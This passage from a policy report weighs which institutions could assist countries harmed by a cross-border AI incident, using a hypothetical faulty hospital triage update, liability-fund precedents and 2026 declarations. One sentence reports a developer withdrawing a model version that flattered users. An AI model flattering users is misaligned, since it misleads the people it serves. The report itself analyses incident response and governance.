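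Oil spills suggest that compensation funds can recover part of what they pay from those responsible. After the Russian tanker *Nakhodka* broke apart off Japan in January 1997, the international funds argued that the ship had been unseaworthy and that its owner should lose the usual limit on liability. In the settlement, the owner and its insurer paid about 42% of the roughly ¥26 billion in compensation, far more than the limit would have required, and the funds paid the rest.

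Tankers must carry insurance, and courts in the treaty's member countries generally enforce one another's judgments in these cases. An AI agreement would need similar rules, or the fund might win a case in one country and collect nothing in another. Developers would also have to pay higher contributions after causing harm, since otherwise a company that escaped a lawsuit would pay no more than a careful competitor.

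Some schemes deliberately shield companies from liability. The COVAX scheme paid only claimants who gave up the right to sue the manufacturer, which helped persuade companies to supply vaccines quickly during a pandemic. Nuclear conventions direct claims to the plant's operator and largely protect its suppliers, partly so that victims know whom to claim from. The case for such protection is weaker for a triage model that hospitals could replace with nurses or a competing product. An AI fund could still simplify claims by accepting them all at one office, while keeping its right to pursue the developer, the host and the hospital for their shares of the compensation.

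## Which institution could run international assistance

An institution has to keep the roster of specialists, hold the emergency fund, and respond when country C's health ministry asks for help. Governments could give that job to an existing body or create a new one. Six tests can help them choose: whether the body has a mandate to respond to incidents, how fast it can act, whether it can get access to the model, whether rival states trust it, whether a country without AI specialists can use it, and whether it has money.

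No candidate does well on all six criteria. The ratings below are judgments, because none of these bodies appears to have led the response to a serious AI incident in a foreign country.

| Candidate | Mandate | Speed | Access to models | Trust among rivals | Use to states without AI specialists | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Research only | Untested | Good, but mostly voluntary | Limited while China is outside | Low unless it helps non-members | National budgets |
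| Computer emergency teams | Security incidents | Hours | None | Damaged | Fair | Little to spare |
| UN office | Discussion, not response | Slow to decide | None | Highest | High | Weak |
| New agency | Whatever its treaty grants | Years to create | Potentially the best | Possibly high | High | New contributions |
| Regional or allied group | Easiest to agree | Fast for members | Depends on where developers are | Low outside the group | Low for outsiders | Good in rich regions |
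| Developers | Voluntary | Fastest | Full, for their own models | Low | Mostly for customers | Ample |

### The network of AI institutes

The strongest technical candidate is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, known until December 2025 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members in 2024 were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They work on methods for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, and have tested models together. The network's remit does not include sending people to places where an AI system has caused harm.

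Just Security proposes turning the institutes into a standing Rapid Response Network. Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, India, Canada and China would make binding commitments to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm from AI crosses a border. Governments would also sign notification agreements requiring each country's authorities to respond as far as their domestic powers allow. The main advantage is speed, because the institutes already exist and the agreements would need no new treaty body. According to Just Security, they could be working within months.

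The triage update adds 40 errors a day, so a 48-hour limit would mean at most 80 more errors while the data was on its way. But the 48 hours would start only once an institute knew that harm had crossed a border, which is the hardest thing to notice about the update. Countries C, D and E would also have to join, or rely on a member to pass the data on.

The promise to respond comes closest to a duty to assist of anything in these proposals, but the reference to domestic powers weakens it. The American and British institutes cannot compel a developer to act, so either country might claim to have met its obligation by forwarding an email. Just Security suggests a minimum response that every member could manage. A useful minimum would be to put the developer's duty engineer on the phone with C's ministry within a day.

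*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, also favours the network. It proposes that the network host teams to diagnose the threat, help contain it and coordinate the international response. The paper suggests starting with the institutes of allied countries, which already trust one another and share intelligence. *Safer together*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that institutes should work more closely together because a security breach in one region could cause failures worldwide.

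However, a response role could damage the institutes' current work. They depend on developers' goodwill for early access to models, and a developer may be less open with people who might later investigate it. The United States made its air accident investigators fully independent of the transport department in 1975 to avoid a related conflict. An institute could reduce the problem by keeping its response staff separate from those who test models before release.

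### Computer emergency teams

The governments and companies that signed the Paris Declaration in November 2026 want alert systems to build on existing incident-response arrangements, including those for cybersecurity. Most countries have a computer emergency response team (CERT), which already has secure channels and people on call. C's CERT could tell every hospital on the first evening to save its logs, and could reach its counterparts in D and E the same night.

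But CERT staff are trained to look for an intruder, and the triage update did not involve one. Services Australia's security staff handled OpenAI's message about Medicare largely as a report of a website flaw. If governments extended the CERTs' role, they would need a simple rule that any report involving an AI system's behaviour also goes to an AI specialist, even if it looks routine.

Politics can also disrupt cooperation between the teams. FIRST, their worldwide association, suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export restrictions, and suspended Russian and Belarusian teams in 2022. A ministry could therefore lose a contact when relations between countries are at their worst.

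Police have a related network with firmer obligations. Just Security mentions the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, whose roughly 80 members must each keep a contact point open day and night to give immediate help, including technical advice and preserving data. The network covers only criminal investigations, so country C could not use it if a badly designed update caused the harm. An AI agreement could copy the duty to preserve data, which would stop a host in country B from deleting the logs while lawyers argued about who may read them.

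### A United Nations office

Chatham House suggests that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents. An organisation can activate its own procedures in a crisis without waiting for its members to negotiate a treaty. C, D and E already belong to the UN, so they would not need to found an institute or join an alliance to qualify for help.

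UN secretary-general António Guterres makes the broader case for working through the UN. He argues that its Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a voice and that its scientific panel gives them all the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Interest is wide, with 135 leaders raising concerns about AI at the 2026 General Assembly, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

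Neither the dialogue nor the panel is an emergency service. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the UN generally cannot override governments on technology, lacks technical capacity and faces spending cuts. Seeking consensus can also limit an agreement to what the most reluctant member will accept.

Some of these weaknesses matter less for assistance than for regulation. The UN's humanitarian office helps direct rescue teams after an earthquake even though it does not own them. A digital office could likewise publish C's request and match it with specialists employed elsewhere, but it would still need A's government to get the developer's cooperation.

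The institution would also need steady funding. In 1927, governments agreed to create an International Relief Union to help countries struck by disaster. The union began work in 1932 with a small initial fund and no reliable income, and it did very little before it gradually ceased to operate.

### A new agency on the nuclear model

OpenAI's Sam Altman told the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world "urgently" needs something like the IAEA for AI. Just Security supports the idea as a long-term aim because such an agency could build trust and verify what developers in rival countries are doing. It considers notification agreements more urgent, and warns that creating the agency could take a decade, as it did with the IAEA.

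The IAEA took less time than that. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957. But its members did not adopt the Assistance Convention until 1986, 29 years later. Creating an AI agency would likewise not automatically create a duty to help.

The best reason to create a new agency is that a treaty could give it access rights that no existing body has. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the main powers would agree. They argue that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through a treaty when it can regulate at home. An agency limited to incidents could ask for less access. C's investigators mainly need to query two versions of the model, and a government might allow that while refusing to let inspectors see the weights.

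### Regional and allied groups

Chatham House suggests that response teams could build on the EU, the G7, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) or the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Such a group can agree on security clearances and the handling of secrets more easily than 190 countries can.

A group's usefulness to C depends on which countries belong to it. A group of rich allies might include A and the developer but none of the affected countries, while a group of neighbours might include C, D and E but no developer. A group can also help non-members. For example, any country can ask for assistance through the EU's civil protection mechanism, which coordinates European disaster relief.

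Regional groups could also share equipment. At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November 2026, participants proposed regional pools of the processors that run AI models, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The pools were meant to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. If the members reserved part of a pool for emergencies, C's evaluators could test an open-weight model without first finding and paying for computers.

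### Developers helping one another

Large developers already exchange some warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes this exchange as informal and ongoing, with companies agreeing on what is useful to share, and contrasts it with reporting to a government, which is a formal response to a particular event. The industry's case has some merit, because an engineer who finds a flaw can warn a rival with a similar model before anyone has worked out which law applies.

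The members' agreement is narrow, though. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), it covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to or manipulation of advanced models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The triage update would probably fall outside it, because nobody attacked the model and the problem was ordinary poor performance.

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, American nuclear operators set up depots in Memphis and Phoenix with pumps, generators and other equipment that can reach any American nuclear plant within 24 hours. They had a strong common interest, since an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them. AI developers compete more directly and may gain customers from a rival's failure.

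Companies could still pool some resources. If the triage system's developer had only 40 employees, it might lack the staff to restore the old version, answer questions from three governments and search its training records in the same week. A larger company could lend it computers and engineers, while investigators without ties to either company ran the decisive tests.

### A new body or several existing ones

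The Future Society, the organisation behind the Athens Roundtable, would spread the work among several institutions. Its May 2026 report, *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure*, proposes six pillars for a distributed infrastructure through which governments, international bodies and leading developers could jointly detect, prepare for and respond to incidents. The Berkman Klein Center introduces the report in a piece of the same name.

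Its wider programme calls for common reporting, secure information sharing, early warning and coordinated response. The first three would help C learn about the update, while coordinated response comes closest to helping C's hospitals deal with it. In October 2026 The Future Society added that governments need to be able to detect and respond to incidents at home, as well as have channels to other countries. This is sensible, because a warning helps little if nobody at the ministry receiving it can act on it.

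Supporters of a new agency can reply that when several institutions share responsibility, often none of them takes it. Suppose C's ministry calls its CERT, which contacts the institutes' network, which contacts A's government, which contacts the developer, which finds the right engineer. If each of the four handovers after the first call takes six hours, help is delayed by a day and patients suffer 40 more harmful errors.

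One office should be responsible for the case from start to finish. A small duty office attached to the institutes' network looks like the best place to begin. It could use the CERTs' contacts at night, accept requests from non-members through the UN, and call the developer and A's government at the same time. Members could turn it into a separate agency later if it proved useful.

Such an office need not cost much. As a rough illustration, the first year might cost about $19 million, or $1.9 million for each of ten members. That would cover 25 staff at $200,000 a year each ($5 million), 20 days of training for 60 specialists at $1,500 a day each ($1.8 million), two exercises ($2 million in total) and an initial emergency fund ($10 million). By comparison, Wilkinson and colleagues cite a forecast that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital investment in 2026, or about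 $19 million every 19 minutes.

The harder problem may be persuading anyone to pay for a service that others will use. Mengesha argues that companies and governments invest too little in the capacity to respond because the costs fall on a few while the benefits are spread among many. Fixed contributions would help because each member would know that the others were paying too.

### What governments agreed in November 2026

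Governments launched or announced three initiatives in November, and none of them contains a duty to assist.

| Initiative | Who supports it | What it offers on incidents | Duty to assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Declaration, also called the Paris Call, 9 November | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch government's list | Alerts, information sharing and a possible cooperation mechanism | No |
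| UN secretary-general's call, 23 November | António Guterres, at a summit in Barbados | A framework for managing AI risks within a year, and more openness about incidents | No |
| Manchester Compact, announced 30 November | Britain, for its 2027 presidency of the G20 | Disclosure of risks and incidents | None announced |

The Paris text, as published by Government.nl, comes closest to setting up an assistance arrangement. It describes rapid alerts as essential to collective responses that help resolve threats and limit their effects. But the signatories commit only to sharing information, and they recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Developers also promise ways to shut down operations within their control, and governments recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.

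Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks teeth. The criticism is fair on incidents, because the declaration sets no deadline for an alert, but the list of supporters has grown. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) names six governments, and the Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

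The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) says Guterres suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Xinhua reports that he also wanted greater transparency about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another. Participants at the Barbados summit went a little further and called for stronger institutions to respond to AI risks, particularly in poorer countries. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to get governments to meet the one-year deadline.

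Britain was planning to take international AI standards to the G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Andy Burnham, the prime minister, then announced that Britain would seek a compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 would bring the United States and China into the same negotiation, which the Paris meeting did not do. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could block a firm obligation.

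Governments have also backed overlapping statements. The Future Society reports that thirty countries and the EU have endorsed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. France, the host of the Paris talks, did not sign a September appeal by leaders from more than twenty countries for stronger human supervision of advanced AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes a US agreement that September between President Trump and technology executives as mainly self-regulation. The US-China incident channel involves notification, but neither country has published a promise of help through it.

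A duty to assist can be modest. Members of the 1990 international convention on oil pollution agree to provide advice, technical support and equipment when another member asks after a serious spill, as far as their capabilities and resources allow. The Paris signatories could adopt a similar provision for AI incidents and add that the developer's home state must use its legal powers to obtain the developer's cooperation.

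### Whether the United States and China must both belong

Just Security proposes including China in the response network from the start, while Chatham House considers a team of allies more feasible. The argument for including both the United States and China is that most leading developers are based there. A network without the United States could struggle to get help from OpenAI, and one without China might learn late about a fault in a Chinese model that hospitals around the world use.

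The opposing worry is that a rival can learn from an incident report how to cause another incident. Officials who expect China or the United States to misuse their data may remove everything useful from their reports before sending them. Wilkinson and colleagues also describe rivalry between the two countries as the main reason that talks on global AI rules have stalled.

Which country's membership matters depends on the incident. If A is the United States and the triage model runs on a company's servers, the network needs American cooperation to restore the old version. If the model is Chinese and open-weight, C's team can test it and return to a saved copy without China's help, though the team may never see the training records. Both countries should be able to join, but the other countries should not wait for them.

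Members could reduce the risk by labelling their reports, as CERTs do with the Traffic Light Protocol, so that the technical details of an exploitable flaw reach only those who need them. The triage warning could go to everyone because it contains little that would help an attacker.

### Whether developers can respond best alone

Developers have a strong argument for handling incidents themselves. OpenAI took only days to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and a committee of foreign officials would probably have taken longer. Only the developer can repair a closed model, and its engineers know which quick changes are likely to cause new problems.

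A developer can respond only to harm it knows about, and it has little ability to find injured patients or keep a hospital running without the model. It also has a reason to play down its own fault. The developer should therefore be allowed to contain the harm immediately, without the response office's permission, but required to preserve the evidence and tell the office what it changed. Outsiders can then check the repair and warn other users.

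Mengesha suggests that companies, governments and others exchange notes before an incident on what each would do in response to a given signal and how it would decide. For instance, the triage developer might plan to restore the old version as soon as a ministry confirms patient harm, while the ministry might plan to confirm harm only after the developer has examined the model. By reading each other's notes, they could discover in an afternoon that each would be waiting for the other.

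### Whether promised help weakens prevention

A hospital that expects free outside help may spend less on preventing incidents. Suppose a hospital has a 2% chance each year of an AI incident that causes $2 million of harm, all of which it eventually pays for. Having staff check a sample of the model's recommendations would cost $10,000 a year and halve the chance of an incident. Outside help would reduce the harm to $800,000 but would itself cost $500,000.

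| Arrangement | Does the hospital pay for checks? | Expected yearly cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| No outside help | Yes, because they save it $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Free help | No, because they save it only $8,000 | $26,000 |
| Help that the hospital pays for | Yes, because they save it $13,000 | $23,000 |

In this example, free help weakens prevention but still leaves the group as a whole better off than no help would. Charging for the help restores the incentive to take care. Free help could make things worse if the team were less effective, or if the precaution were cheaper and better.

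A poor hospital may be unable to pay after an incident, and refusing help would hurt its patients. The response office could instead require precautions when a country joins, such as recording the model's version with every recommendation. It should also charge the developer when a flaw in the model caused the incident, so that the developer has a reason to take precautions too.

### Whether a disaster has to come first

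Wilkinson and colleagues argue that international rules rarely emerge from foresight alone, and that a crisis may break the deadlock over AI. They do not want a crisis, and they advise preparing agreements now so that officials do not have to negotiate from scratch during an emergency.

Chornobyl is the best evidence for this view. Governments adopted the conventions on early notification and assistance on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, and experts negotiated the texts in only about four weeks. But they could build on voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published on emergency assistance in 1984 and on exchanging information in 1985. Both the Soviet Union and the United States were also already IAEA members.

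Other disasters had quite different results.

| Disaster | What already existed | What governments agreed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, United States, 1979 | IAEA | No treaty on assistance. The IAEA began voluntary safety reviews in 1982 |
| Bhopal gas leak, India, 1984 | International Labour Organization | A convention on preventing industrial accidents in 1993, which few countries have ratified |
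| Chornobyl, 1986 | IAEA and its guidelines | Two conventions within five months |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Alaska, 1989 | International Maritime Organization | The oil pollution convention 20 months later |
| Fukushima, 2011 | IAEA and both nuclear conventions | A non-binding action plan within six months |
| WannaCry malware, 2017 | CERTs and police networks | No treaty on assistance |

Every case in the table had an existing institution, so having one clearly isn't enough. The number of deaths doesn't explain the results either. The leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people, while the *Exxon Valdez* spill killed none directly. Harm across borders surely helped after Chornobyl, but the *Exxon Valdez* spill led to a treaty even though the oil stayed in Alaska, and WannaCry spread to about 150 countries without leading to one. Six cases are too few to show which conditions matter most.

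Bhopal may be the most worrying comparison for AI. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and nearly all the victims were Indian. Other governments sympathized but had little fear that the gas would reach their own countries. A faulty model that harmed patients only in a few poor countries might draw a similarly weak response from other governments.

Governments have reached some agreements without a disaster on the scale of Chornobyl. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden signed a mutual assistance agreement for radiation accidents with the IAEA in 1963, 23 years before the global convention. Governments also adopted the framework treaty on the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before scientists published the discovery of the hole over Antarctica. Before a disaster, an agreement among a few countries or a modest first step seems more achievable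 than a global treaty with strong obligations.

Chatham House gives three conditions for a ready-made agreement. Officials should settle its main obligations and wording in advance, build it in parts that they can adapt to the crisis, and have the means to carry it out. Chatham House's example is an American-led amendment on refrigerant gases, which existed in draft for years before countries adopted it in Kigali in 2016. The case supports having a draft ready, but it is little evidence of how well a draft would work in an emergency, because no sudden disaster preceded the adoption.

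The speed of the 1986 negotiations also had drawbacks. The two conventions did not settle who should compensate farmers outside the Soviet Union for contaminated land and food, and the Assistance Convention lets a state refuse a request. A crisis may make governments willing to sign clauses that are already drafted but leave them little time to negotiate new ones. A draft convention on AI should therefore include the difficult clauses from the start, especially the home state's duty to obtain the developer's help and the investigators' right to test the model.
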